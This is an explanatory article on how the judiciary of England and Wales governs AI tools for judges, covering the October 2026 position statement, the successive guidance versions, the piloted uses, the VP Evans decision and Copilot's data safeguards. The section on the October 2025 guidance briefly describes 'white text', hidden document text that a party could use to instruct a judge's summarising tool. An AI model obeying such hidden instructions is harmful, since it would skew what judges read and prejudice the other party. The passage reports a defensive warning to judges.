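# Safeguards and testing of AI tools used by judges in England and Wales

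## The October 2026 statement and the bodies behind it

Judges in England and Wales have had an artificial intelligence (AI) assistant on their work computers since 2025, and the judiciary has run trials of other tools that summarise documents, transcribe speech and build chronologies. On 9 October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published a policy for adopting such tools, the *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (the "position statement"). The judiciary describes its approach as "cautious but positive". It will adopt AI to support judicial decision-making, not to replace it, and it promises "strict safeguards and robust testing". Any use of AI must also support the administration of justice, safeguard judicial independence and maintain public confidence.

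The later provisions turn these promises into duties. Under the central one, quoted by Neil Rose (2026) in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, the responsible judicial office holder (a judge, magistrate or tribunal member) must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it. *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (Scottish Legal News) reports that judges may use only approved tools, and that a central steering group must assess new products before they go ahead. The Judicial College will continue to teach judges about AI. The judiciary also undertakes to revisit its approach as pilots (limited, controlled trials) and daily use reveal new risks.

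Sir Colin Birss issued the statement as lead judge for AI, the senior judge responsible for AI policy across the judiciary. He was then president of the Business and Property Division, and at the start of November 2026 he became Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice. He kept the AI role. On 9 November, *New master of the rolls to give Glasgow lecture on AI*, in Scottish Legal News, gave him both titles and dated his appointment as lead judge for AI to 2023. He also chairs the group that applies the policy, and now leads the civil courts, where many judges will work under it.

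### What the tools do

Most of the tools that summarise or draft depend on a large language model. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025) defines this as a model that learns to predict "the next best word or part of a word" after training on enormous quantities of text. A user types a request, called a prompt. The model calculates which fragment of text is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats this until the answer is complete. To summarise a witness statement, the user includes it in the prompt, and the model produces the kind of text that usually follows such a request.

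Prediction of this sort often gives correct answers, but it includes no step that checks the answer against the facts. The result is the most likely combination of words, which, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns judges, is "not necessarily the most accurate answer". When a model produces something false and presents it as fact, the error is called a hallucination. The best-known examples in court are invented cases and citations, but misstatements of real laws and plain factual errors also count. Hallucinations are hard to spot because they are written as fluently as the rest of the text. A judge can look up the name of an invented case, but can find an invented detail in a summary, such as a date or an admission the witness never made, only by going back to the document.

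Automatic transcription software turns recorded speech into text by estimating which words best fit the sounds, using the neighbouring words to choose between words that sound alike. It can therefore make mistakes with an unusual surname, an unfamiliar accent or two people talking at once, and a single missed "not" reverses the meaning of an answer. A judge who doubts a line of transcript can play back that part of the recording. Checking a summary takes longer, because the judge may have to search the whole document for what the summary left out.

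### Who runs the courts and who supplies the software

Such tools are attractive because they could save time, which the courts are short of. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026), the Crown Court, which tries the more serious crimes, had 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, up from 38,341 at the end of 2019.

Ministers want judges to have AI tools, and the government controls much of the funding and administration through which judges would get them. In June 2026 the Deputy Prime Minister, David Lammy, announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court and tools for judges. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026) linked the announcement directly to the record backlog. In September the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, argued that the government could not leave courts "stuck in the analogue age" while the big City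 law firms moved ahead, as Rose (2026) reported in *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*.

Four bodies share the work. They are easy to confuse, because three of them belong to the same government department.

The Lady Chief Justice heads the judiciary of England and Wales, which consists of judges, magistrates and tribunal members. Section 7 of the Constitutional Reform Act 2005, *President of the Courts of England and Wales*, makes her responsible for the training and guidance of judges. The money for this comes from the Lord Chancellor, a government minister, who allocates the judiciary's resources after discussion with her, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Lady Chief Justice*. A separate judge, the Senior President of Tribunals, leads the tribunals.

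The Judicial Office supports judges with training, legal and policy advice, human resources and communications. Its staff are civil servants and it is formally an office of the Ministry of Justice, but according to its *About us* page, it reports to the Lord Chief Justice and the Senior President of Tribunals.

His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS) runs the courts from day to day and provides their infrastructure. It is an agency of the Ministry of Justice but, unusually, operates as a partnership between the Lord Chancellor and the Lord Chief Justice (HM Courts & Tribunals Service, 2014, *Framework Document*). Neither may intervene in daily operations, and the agency's staff are jointly responsible to both. A board oversees the agency, and the chair refers any question the board cannot agree on to the two partners. Three judges sit on the present board alongside executives and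 a senior policy official (HM Courts & Tribunals Service, *Our governance*).

The Ministry of Justice is the department that makes policy under ministers. The Lord Chancellor answers to Parliament for the courts, and has statutory duties to uphold the independence of the judiciary and to ensure an efficient system that supports the courts' business. An AI tool that speeds up cases and shapes what judges read bears on both duties.

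The executive has always supplied judges with buildings, furniture and computers, and this is not generally thought to make them less independent. Software that summarises evidence is different because it determines which facts a judge sees first and which are left out. Whoever provides the tool may also choose the underlying model, write its standing instructions, decide when to update it and keep a record of what judges typed into it, possibly about cases they have yet to decide. The state is also a party to many court cases. It prosecutes crimes, defends its decisions on immigration and benefits, and answers claims for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. If the state is a party to a case and also supplies the software the judge uses to read both sides' papers, the other side has reason to ask how that software works, even if every official involved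 acts in good faith.

The AI planned for the Crown Court could come close to doing the judge's own task. The Ministry of Justice intends to trial AI that analyses case material, conducts legal research and identifies cases ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News (*England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*). The judiciary's guidance does not recommend using AI for legal research.

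Ministers accept that judges make their own rules on AI. In a written answer on 20 November 2025, Sackman (2025), in *Courts: Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the judiciary is constitutionally independent and has its own procedures and policies for AI. Levitt (2025), also a minister, repeated the point on 30 December in *Courts: Artificial Intelligence*. In practice, though, judges and the Ministry of Justice share some technology. Sackman also said that judges, "like civil servants within the Ministry of Justice", have secure versions of Microsoft Copilot, a commercial assistant, and that its deployment to judges went through a data protection impact assessment.

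The judiciary has less control over funding. The Lord Chancellor tries to agree the HMCTS budget with the Lord Chief Justice but makes the final allocation. A Lord Chief Justice who objects can put the objection on record with the Lord Chancellor and with Parliament, as HM Courts & Tribunals Service provides, but can do little more. Although the judiciary can refuse a tool it distrusts, it largely depends on the ministry to pay for one it prefers.

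### Legal standing

The position statement is an internal policy that the judiciary has chosen to publish. According to its fourth paragraph, it "guides senior judiciary" who work with the Judicial Office, HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice on AI adoption. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary lists training, pilots, governance, communications and transparency among the matters the statement covers.

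The closest the statement comes to having a statutory footing is the Lord Chief Justice's general responsibility for the guidance of judges under the 2005 Act. It is not legislation or one of the procedural rules that committees write for civil, criminal and family cases under powers Parliament gave them. It is also not a practice direction, the formal instrument senior judges use to supplement those rules.

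This affects how binding the word "must" is. A judge who summarised a case file with an unapproved chatbot would breach the judiciary's policy, and senior judges could take that up with the judge. The breach would not by itself be unlawful, and a party could not enforce the policy as it could a rule of court. Data protection legislation would still cover personal information in the file, and the parties would keep their ordinary right to a fair hearing. One practical advantage of the informality is that the judiciary can revise the statement as quickly as the technology changes, without waiting for a committee or Parliament, though it can loosen the safeguards just as quickly.

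### The guidance for individual judges

The position statement came almost three years after the judiciary first advised its members on AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2023) appeared on 12 December 2023, when judges had no secure AI tool of their own, and dealt mainly with public chatbots such as ChatGPT. Judges were to check any information from an AI tool before relying on it and to take personal responsibility for material issued in their name. Until tools designed for the courts became available, they were to assume that any AI tool could make public anything they typed into it. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Guidance issued for judicial office holders on the use of AI* (2023) notes that the judiciary called the document the "first step" in a planned suite of work.

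The second version, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) of 14 April, introduced the secure tool, Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Judges could now use it through their official accounts, with an assurance that the data they entered would stay private. The guidance therefore narrowed its warning about all AI tools to cover only public ones. The glossary grew from six terms to thirteen, and the new terms included hallucination. The judiciary also added an instruction that when people who represent themselves seem to have used a chatbot, the judge should tell them that they are responsible for what they put before the court.

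The third version is dated 8 October 2025, although *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance for judicial office holders*, from the barristers' chambers Doughty Street Chambers, gives the date of the update as 31 October. The third version's most important addition is a rule that judges "must always read the underlying documents", because AI cannot replace a judge's direct engagement with the evidence. A judge may use an AI summary as a guide to the papers but must still read them, which limits how much time the tool can save.

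The October version also warns about "white text", which is text hidden in a document, for instance in white type on a white page, so that a computer reads it but a human does not. A party could use it to give instructions to the judge's summarising tool. The judiciary also dropped its earlier advice to prefer paid subscriptions, and instead told judges to make sure that a tool is secure before they use it. It warned that wrong answers "are not infrequent".

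The October document drops the section on Copilot Chat without explanation and does not mention the product. Yet the announcement, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), still highlights Copilot Chat and describes the new text as a replacement for the December 2023 guidance. Both details fit the April version, so the judiciary probably reused its earlier announcement. The minister's answer that November confirms that judges still had Copilot.

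The two documents broadly cover different matters. The guidance covers the conduct of individual judges and their staff, including what to type, what to check and what to ask a litigant. The position statement covers institutional choices, such as which tools to test and who approves them. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary goes further, saying that the statement "complements, and does not overlap with" the guidance.

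The position statement includes a rule about individual conduct, the duty to review, verify and approve every output. The guidance has a looser version, under which judges must check the accuracy of information before they use it.

The two documents differ on public chatbots. The guidance explains how to switch off chat history in ChatGPT and warns judges not to enter anything confidential, which assumes that some judges will use it. The position statement allows only approved tools for judicial purposes, which rules out public chatbots for that work. The position statement presumably prevails because it is later and stricter, but its stated audience is senior judges and officials, and the guidance written for every judge still contains the older advice.

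## What judges may and may not use AI for

The judiciary has piloted AI on seven kinds of supporting task and does not allow AI to decide cases. Many tasks fall between the two, because much of the work of deciding a case is preparation, such as choosing what to read first, working out the order of events and noticing that two documents contradict each other.

### The piloted uses

The judiciary began with lower-risk applications in controlled settings, according to Scottish Legal News. The table lists the seven uses by how close the output is to the decision, starting with the most distant.

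| Use | What goes in | What comes out | What the judge still does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Administrative and leadership tasks | Emails, files, recordings of meetings | Draft replies, minutes, search results | Corrects the drafts and decides what to send |
| Transcribing | Recorded speech | A written record | Compares doubtful passages with the recording |
| Rewriting in accessible language | A judgment, order or letter | A plainer version | Makes sure the legal meaning is the same |
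| Redacting | A document containing private details | A copy with those details marked or removed | Decides what the public may see |
| Summarising | Statements, submissions, reports | A shorter account | Reads the originals and corrects the summary |
| Building chronologies | Documents that mention dated events | A list of events in order | Resolves disputed dates and adds missing events |
| Analysing documents | A set of case papers | Answers to questions about them | Weighs the evidence and draws the conclusions |

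Administrative work is the least contentious use of AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance lists writing and prioritising emails, summarising meetings and composing memoranda as examples, and also suggests using AI to find topics for a presentation. Birss described his own use in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026), a speech to City solicitors on 22 April. Leadership judges, who manage other judges as well as hearing cases, have a form of Copilot that finds things in their emails and files, so he no longer runs word searches on old messages. A mistake here usually wastes some of the judge's time. Prioritising emails is riskier because an urgent application could sit unread if the tool ranks it low.

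When Birss spoke, the judiciary, HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice were still exploring an in-house transcription tool, which he called "very exciting" and thought could make a big difference in every court and tribunal. A hearing transcript needs to be more reliable than meeting minutes, because an appeal court may depend on it to learn what a witness said.

Rewriting a document in plainer language can alter a legal duty, even if the changes of wording are small. For example, an order might require a claimant to file a list of losses by 4pm on 1 March, or the court will strike out the claim. A friendlier version might read "please send us your list of losses by 1 March", which leaves out the hour and the penalty. People without a lawyer are the most likely to rely on the plain version and the least likely to notice what it omits.

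Redaction means removing names, addresses and other private details. Birss described a related use, anonymising judgments, which matters most in family cases because judges can publish more of them if nobody can identify the children. The judge writes the judgment as normal, then the AI suggests details to remove, and the judge accepts or rejects each one. Some judges told Birss that the tool had picked out combinations of facts that were less obvious than a name. For instance, a village and a parent's job may each be harmless alone but can together identify a family, which lawyers call jigsaw identification. The judge remains responsible for the final version, including anything the tool missed.

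When AI produces summaries and chronologies, its output starts to affect how the judge sees the dispute. A chronology might contain the entry "12 March: tenant reports leak". If the landlord denies ever receiving a report, the entry presents one side's allegation as an agreed fact, and the judge has to restore the words "tenant says". Summaries can similarly mislead through what they emphasise.

"Document analysis", the vaguest item on the list, could cover very different requests. A judge might ask a tool to find every mention of a particular payment, which is little more than a search. A judge might also ask whether a witness's account fits the bank records, and the answer to that is close to a finding about whether to believe the witness.

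Once Birss has finished writing a judgment, he also asks the secure Copilot on his computer to identify any internal inconsistencies in it. He finds this "remarkably effective". He does not always agree with the suggestions, but he has clarified the wording of draft judgments as a result.

Birss told the solicitors that judges may choose whether to use AI, but that those who do must use a secure system and take full responsibility for whatever goes out in their name.

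### The prohibition

Scottish Legal News reports that, under the position statement, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion.

The outcome is the order the judge makes, such as upholding a claim or sending a defendant to prison for two years. Reasoning is how the judge gets from the law and the facts to that order. Assessing evidence means deciding what happened, often by choosing between witnesses who contradict each other. Discretion covers the choices the law leaves to the judge, such as whether to give a party more time or who should pay the costs.

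The ban on determining outcomes is fairly clear. A judge who typed both sides' arguments into an AI tool and adopted whatever answer it gave would breach it. "Displace" is harder to apply, because a tool can influence a judge's reasoning without replacing it. A judge might read an AI summary, form a view partly because of it, read the papers and then reach a decision. That judge has still reasoned, and most people would say the summary has not displaced that reasoning, even if a different summary would have led to a different result.

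The judiciary's guidance instead sorts tasks by how well AI performs them. Summarising large bodies of text, preparing presentations and administrative work are "potentially useful". Legal research and legal analysis are "not recommended". The guidance advises against research because AI tools are a poor way to find new information that the judge cannot verify independently, although they may help a judge recall material that he or she would recognise as correct. It advises against analysis because "current public AI chatbots" do not reason convincingly. Neither list includes redaction, chronologies or accessible language.

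These objections depend on the state of the technology in October 2025, and they weaken as the tools improve. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who preceded Birss as Master of the Rolls, discussed earlier doubts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a lecture in Edinburgh on 30 April (Vos, 2026). He said that sceptics' predictions that AI would never be useful, or would never stop inventing case names and facts, "have already largely been falsified". The position statement, by contrast, prohibits AI from deciding a case however accurate it is.

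The guidance therefore needs regular revision, and the judiciary could reasonably move legal research from one list to the other if a good enough tool appeared. Changing the limit in the position statement would be a much bigger step, because it would change who decides cases.

### Where the line is hard to draw

Two accurate AI summaries of the same papers can lead a judge to read a case differently. For example, an employee might claim that her employer dismissed her for complaining about safety, in a case with 400 pages of papers. One summary opens with her three warnings for lateness and mentions the safety complaint in its last sentence. Another opens with the complaint and adds that all three warnings came after it. A judge who starts with the first summary will probably read the file as a case about lateness, and one who starts with the second will look for retaliation.

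This could happen with a single tool. Birss pointed out in April that these systems do not answer the same question the same way every time, so two judges with the same papers, or one judge on two different days, could receive summaries with different emphases.

Neither judge in the example has broken a rule. The guidance requires judges to read the underlying documents, which protects the employee well if the summary omits her complaint, because the judge will still come across it. It protects her less well against the summary's emphasis, because the judge may already have a theory of the case by the time he or she reaches the complaint on page 300. A judge could read the papers before the summary, but would then save little time.

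Judges have always relied on other people to select material for them, which is a good reply to this worry. Barristers open a case with a skeleton argument, a written outline that puts their client's best points first, and a judge's assistants may prepare notes on the papers. But everyone knows which side wrote a skeleton argument, and the other side can answer it. An AI summary has no declared side, so its emphasis is easier to mistake for neutrality, and a party who has not seen it cannot correct it.

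Birss's check for inconsistencies is easier to justify, because the judge has already reasoned the matter through and the tool only points out possible inconsistencies in the draft. These will usually be trivial, such as a date that appears in two forms, but occasionally one could be serious. If a judge accepts a witness's account at paragraph 20 and rejects the same account at paragraph 60, correcting the contradiction might change who wins. Even then, the use seems to be permitted, because the judge has to work out which paragraph is wrong. The check is still a kind of analysis, however, and the guidance advises against using public chatbots for legal analysis. Birss's check falls outside that advice only because he uses a secure tool.

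The hardest case is one in which a tool recommends an outcome and a judge approves it. Formally the judge has decided, and could truthfully claim to have reviewed, verified and approved the output, as the position statement requires. In August 2026 Vos warned that the line between assisting a judge and making the decision would become harder to maintain as the technology improves (Legal Cheek, 2026). He imagined a judge with 1,000 decisions to approve, and thought that "economic and time pressures will inevitably lead to judicial approval" of what the machine recommends. If the judge spent half an hour reading each file, the work would take more than twelve working weeks. At a minute each, it would take about 17 hours. A court that adopted such a system to save time would be under pressure to work closer to the second speed, and at that speed the machine is determining the outcomes, whatever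 the policy requires.

Lawyers Weekly, covering the same remarks, reports that Vos thinks AI advising judges on outcomes is still "some way ahead" in common law countries, where law develops largely through judges' decisions. None of the seven piloted uses involves recommending an outcome.

### A judge's own account: VP Evans v HMRC

One published decision shows how a judge has tried to stay within the permitted uses of AI. The First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC*, released on 22 August 2025, ends with a section (paragraphs 42 to 49) in which Judge Christopher McNall explains how he used AI. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* described it as apparently the first published UK judicial decision of its kind.

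HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, had concluded that eleven appellants owed capital gains tax on arrangements involving offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake before interest. McNall had to rule on the appellants' application for HMRC to disclose five categories of documents, not on whether they owed the tax. By agreement, he decided the application on the papers, without a hearing.

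He gave several reasons for thinking that this application suited AI. It was a self-contained question of case management, and everything the parties had to say was in their written submissions and the other materials before him. He heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anybody was honest.

McNall used Copilot Chat "principally" to summarise the documents. He does not list what he entered, but it was presumably the material he lists as having considered: the application, HMRC's response and three further rounds of argument, all with their enclosures. He treated the summaries "only as a first-draft" and satisfied himself that they were accurate. The term "first-draft" suggests that he edited the summaries into the passages setting out each side's position, though he does not identify any such passages. He did not use AI for legal research.

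He wrote that he did the rest himself, including weighing and evaluating the arguments and framing the order. The text supports him, because it shows him exercising discretion and giving reasons a reader can follow. He ordered HMRC to search again for the first two categories and to disclose what it found even if it damaged HMRC's own case, which he acknowledged departed from the usual rule. On the next two, which covered correspondence, he rejected HMRC's complaint of a "fishing exercise" but narrowed the request by taxpayer, year and subject, a compromise neither side had proposed. He refused the fifth, which covered HMRC's internal documents and its exchanges with foreign tax authorities, because their relevance was doubtful and states have an interest in keeping such exchanges confidential.

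The decision also shows how much can depend on a detail in the papers, even in an application as suitable as this one. McNall doubted that HMRC had searched properly, partly because the appellants held eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list. HMRC had by then disclosed 417 documents. A summary could easily mention the 417 and omit the eight, making the search look thorough. McNall evidently knew both facts, but he does not explain how he checked the summaries, so nobody outside the tribunal can tell whether Copilot included the eight or he found them himself.

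McNall gave a legal basis for using AI. In June 2024 the Senior President of Tribunals had told tribunals to make full use of "any tools and techniques" that help them produce decisions swiftly, and McNall regarded AI as one of these tools. He wrote that this was the first decision in which he had "grasped the nettle" of using it, and that the April 2025 guidance had "mandated" Copilot Chat. That is stronger than Birss's account, in which each judge chooses whether to use AI.

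No rule required the judge to disclose his use of AI. He noted that judges need not generally describe their research or preparatory work, but thought it appropriate to do so "in this case". His closing paragraph suggests a further reason. In it he quoted a test from *Medpro Healthcare v HMRC*, a decision of the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from his own tribunal. Under that test, a fair reading of the decision must make clear that the judge has "brought their own independent judgment to bear". By explaining where his use of AI ended, he helped readers apply the test to him.

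The test relies on the finished text. It would expose a judge who pasted in an answer with no real reasons, but it would be less useful for detecting a machine's reasoning in a fluent, well-organised decision, because that would read much like a decision the judge had reasoned through.

The barrister McGurk (2025), commenting on the case in *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, approved of the disclosure. McGurk expected that tribunals' openness about the least controversial uses would make AI seem normal in court, and that "more expansive uses" would probably follow.

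### The Crown Court assistants

The government announced some of those more expansive uses in June 2026. The AI assistants that David Lammy promised for the Crown Court would analyse case material, research the law and pick out cases ready for trial. *UK Government to develop artificial intelligence legal assistants* (So, 2026) reports that judges were also looking to use AI to collate similar proceedings.

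Using AI for legal research is hard, but possible, to reconcile with the guidance, which warns against using it to find new information that the judge cannot verify. A specialist tool could link each proposition to a case in an authoritative database, where the judge could read it. But according to Rose, an approved tool must have web access disabled. A research tool would therefore need its own up-to-date collection of the law. Otherwise it would rely on what its model learned in training, which is what the guidance warns about. Even with a good database, the judge can check only the cases that the tool finds, and it would be hard to notice if the tool had missed a case that supported the opposite conclusion.

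Identifying cases that are ready for trial is partly administrative. Software can check whether an expert's report has arrived or whether the defence has filed its statement. But it takes judgement to decide whether the prosecution has disclosed enough, or whether a vulnerable witness will be able to give evidence in time. A case that the tool marks as unready may go further back in a queue of more than 80,000, perhaps with the defendant in custody. Judges keep their discretion if they treat the tool's list as a prompt to look at a case, but they in effect delegate it to the tool if they take cases from the top of the list without looking at the ones below.

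In June, a trial of the assistants was only planned. The pilots the judiciary listed in October cover document analysis, which overlaps with one of the assistants' three planned functions, but not the other two, legal research and identifying trial-ready cases. This suggests that any testing of those two had not yet shaped the judiciary's policy. As new uses, they would also have to pass an assessment by the central steering group, regardless of what ministers had announced.

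### Whether AI should ever decide cases

Vos and Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the Supreme Court, have made the fullest public arguments about where all this should lead.

In his Edinburgh lecture, Vos predicted that dedicated programs would be able to decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges. He expected courts to use them at first only where the parties agreed, but thought agreement would "rapidly become automatic" once people saw how much faster and cheaper the programs were. His example was compensation for personal injury, where a group of French academics had recommended considering AI. Vos described assessing damages as largely a mechanical exercise for a machine with access to all the relevant recent decisions. He noted that judges in China, Brazil and Argentina already use AI extensively to inform their decisions.

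He thinks people should give up the right to a human judge only with fully informed consent, and only after a careful public debate and a change in the law. In his view, judicial decisions differ from other official decisions because a court is the last place where people can challenge what officials decide. If the government uses AI to set somebody's pension, that person can dispute the amount in court, but nobody can appeal against the final court's decision. He also raised the "massively difficult question" of whether a machine could ever be the independent and impartial tribunal that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees.

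Vos has kept to this position in several speeches. At the Old Bailey in February 2026 he said that human judges "must be central to final justice decisions", according to the New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026). Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes* quotes him asking how courts should deliver justice when AI can decide civil and criminal cases "as or more reliably than humans", so he was not assuming that humans would remain more accurate. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, given in Sydney in August, he said that resisting autonomous machine decisions made without consent is an essential element of the rule of law.

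His reasons for keeping human judges have more to do with people than with error rates. He says human judges should make the final appellate decisions about basic rights and develop legal principles as society changes. Machines decide quickly, but people need time to understand a decision and longer to accept it, and other people can help them do both. Public confidence in the system matters as much as the precise result.

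*Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (Scottish Legal News, 10 June 2026) summarises a *Daily Telegraph* article in which he accepted that AI can be invaluable for finding a way through huge quantities of material, especially in complex fraud cases. But he argued that it lacks "an ability to empathise with human beings", which he regards as one of a judge's most important qualities. What judges do "cannot be reduced to mere analytical logic", he said, because impressions and moral and emotional responses matter too. A judge who checks AI material should therefore look for nuance, context and moral sensitivity as well as accuracy. Sumption also thinks that ministers who hope AI will improve the courts may be "disappointed".

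The empathy argument is strong when a judge sentences a young offender or decides where a child will live, but weaker for a parking ticket, where the issue may be whether the driver paid before 6pm. Some judges would let AI handle disputes of that kind. According to Janes (2026), in *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court told a London conference that there was "definitely scope" for AI in decision-making, and gave traffic and parking disputes as examples. Sumption could answer that even a small dispute may be serious for the person who loses it.

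Sumption and Vos disagree most directly about what the public will accept. Sumption believes people will accept an adverse decision less readily if it seems to come from a machine. Vos thinks it quite likely that people will come to accept machine-enabled decisions in small disputes, at least at the first hearing, because they cost less. Their disagreement is partly factual, and McGurk notes that researchers are studying how litigants respond to different uses of AI by tribunals. Both could be right, since people may choose the cheaper option beforehand and resent it if they lose.

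Consent is the weak point in Vos's scheme. If a machine would decide in a week and a human judge in eighteen months, a small business waiting for payment may feel it has no real choice. Vos warned in Edinburgh that the pressure of large caseloads could push courts into machine decisions without enough thought about which cases suit them. He wants the profession to settle the boundaries soon. Legal Futures reports that he praised the Standing International Forum of Commercial Courts, which brings together commercial courts from different countries, for seeking to draw up principles on machine-made and machine-assisted decisions.

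According to press reports, the prohibition in the position statement has no exception for consent. Even if both sides wanted a machine to decide their parking dispute, a judge in England and Wales would still have to decide it. Vos's approach would require the judiciary to rewrite that rule and Parliament to change the law. Birss, who wrote the rule, now holds the office Vos held when he argued for that approach.

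## The technical conditions a tool must meet

A judge may use only an approved tool for judicial work. Rose reports that the tool's features must include UK data residency, enterprise data protection and disabled web access. The word "include" suggests that these are minimum requirements and that the steering group can ask for more. All three features concern where information goes rather than accuracy, so a tool could have them all and still misstate a witness's evidence.

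### The two systems judges already have

In his April speech to the City solicitors, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Birss said judges had two AI systems that the judiciary was satisfied were secure. One is a form of Microsoft Copilot, available to every judge in England and Wales. HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice developed the other in-house.

Copilot comes in two versions. All judges have Copilot Chat, which they open in a web browser or a Microsoft app after signing in to eJudiciary, the judiciary's IT platform. It works on what the judge types or uploads, and Microsoft states that its users cannot call up their organisation's files, emails or chats in a prompt. The fuller version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, can search that material. Sackman told Parliament that the Judicial Office bought 300 licences for it in July 2025 for leadership judges, ranging from the Lady Chief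 Justice to regional judges and the Chief Coroner.

An AI assistant that searches every file a judge's account can open is more useful but riskier. Offices often give people access to more files than they need, which does little harm while nobody knows the files are there. But the assistant may bring up a forgotten file, such as a complaint about a colleague, in answer to an unrelated question.

Ministers cite a data protection impact assessment as the safeguard for Copilot. In such an assessment, an organisation describes how it will use personal data, identifies the risks to the people concerned and decides how to reduce them. Sackman did not tell Parliament what risks the assessment found, what changed as a result or whether it covered both versions of Copilot.

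Less is publicly known about the in-house system, which Birss did not name. In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, Sargeant (2026) mentions "Secure AI Assistants" that HMCTS provides to courts in several jurisdictions. These may be the same system.

The best-described in-house product is a transcription tool. According to the Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts*, it transcribes evidence, arguments and oral decisions as people speak, and turns them into structured case notes. The description omits where the tool runs, which model it uses and how long it keeps recordings. In April Birss said the judiciary was still looking at transcription. By the autumn, the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* reported that the tool, there called Judicial Transcribe, was in use throughout the Immigration and Asylum Chamber. The ministry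 had not yet published the tool's entry under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's format for explaining such tools to the public. The UK government also plans to study whether the technology is accurate enough for Crown Court transcripts, which contractors now produce.

A tool described as "in-house" may still use a model from an outside company. Sargeant mapped 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system and found that the model behind 26 of them was undisclosed. Another six used commercial AI that their developers did not identify. Even when a closed commercial model is named, outsiders can only test how it behaves, because they cannot examine its training data or internal settings.

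### UK data residency

UK data residency means that the supplier keeps the data in UK data centres. A large cloud company could otherwise store a family judgment in any of the many countries where it has data centres. Keeping the judgment in the UK avoids the legal complications of sending personal data abroad. It also prevents foreign police from getting the file simply by taking an order to a data centre in their own country.

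However, a supplier may store a document in one country and process it in another. When its processors are busy, it may send the text to spare ones elsewhere. According to an unsigned guide to suppliers' terms, BAA Atlas' *Does Microsoft 365 Copilot train on your data?*, Microsoft's terms in the European Union let it process Copilot requests outside the EU at peak times, and its promise to keep data in the region does not cover the Anthropic models that Copilot also offers. British judges may have stricter terms, but neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports whether the judiciary's condition covers processing as well as storage.

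Where data is stored also does not determine who can demand or read it. Microsoft is an American company, and the US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to require a provider to hand over data it controls, even if it stores the data abroad. Data residency also does not restrict officials in Britain who have administrator access to the system.

### Enterprise data protection

"Enterprise data protection" is Microsoft's name for a set of commitments to organisations that use its products. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary used the phrase to describe Copilot Chat in April 2025. Enterprise data protection is now a condition for every approved tool, so other suppliers presumably have to offer equivalent terms.

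The protection applies when users sign in with a work account. Microsoft then encrypts the chat and does not use the prompts or answers to train its foundation models, the general-purpose models behind its products. According to its *Privacy and protections*, Microsoft processes prompts and answers inside the "service boundary", where its security, privacy and compliance commitments apply. Microsoft told a user that it also logs prompts and answers, and that the customer decides how long to keep the log.

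These terms address the danger Birss described, that public systems could learn from what people entered. If a company trained a model on a statement containing a witness's new address, the model might later repeat the address to a stranger. Under enterprise data protection, the company does not use the statement for training.

The judiciary still has to trust the supplier to keep these promises. Encryption protects a document in storage and in transit, but the service normally has to decrypt the text before the model can process it. A software fault or a dishonest employee could expose the text at that point.

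The log is also sensitive. If a judge asks Copilot whether her draft finding that a father lied is consistent with a later paragraph, the log will hold that provisional finding, perhaps days before the parties hear it. She would control who saw handwritten notes, but according to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, administrators at an organisation that uses Copilot can search its stored conversations.

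### Disabled web access

Disabling web access prevents a tool from searching the web while it prepares an answer. The judge still reaches Copilot over the internet, and the model still runs in a data centre.

When web search is on, Copilot turns the user's prompt into a short query, sends it to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and uses the results in its answer. Microsoft says that different terms apply to the query than to the rest of the chat. A judge deciding where a disabled child should go to school might ask about the child's rare syndrome. If the query included the syndrome and the town, it could identify the child.

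Microsoft promises to treat queries as confidential, and not to use them to improve Bing or share them with advertisers. It advises customers to leave web search on by default, but the judiciary has decided to turn it off. The judiciary can enforce this centrally because, according to a Microsoft notice, users cannot turn web search back on once an administrator disables it. The safeguard therefore does not depend on each judge remembering it.

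The setting also keeps web pages out of the answer, which matters for fairness. Judges decide cases on the evidence before the court, and each side can respond to what the other has filed. A tool with web search could add a newspaper's allegation about the defendant to a summary of the case papers. The defendant would have no chance to respond to it, and the judge might not notice that it came from outside the file.

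The drawback is that the tool cannot check its answers against live sources to see whether a case exists, whether a higher court has overturned it or whether Parliament has amended a statute since the model's training. The judge has to do this separately, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges to check the final material against "maintained authoritative legal sources".

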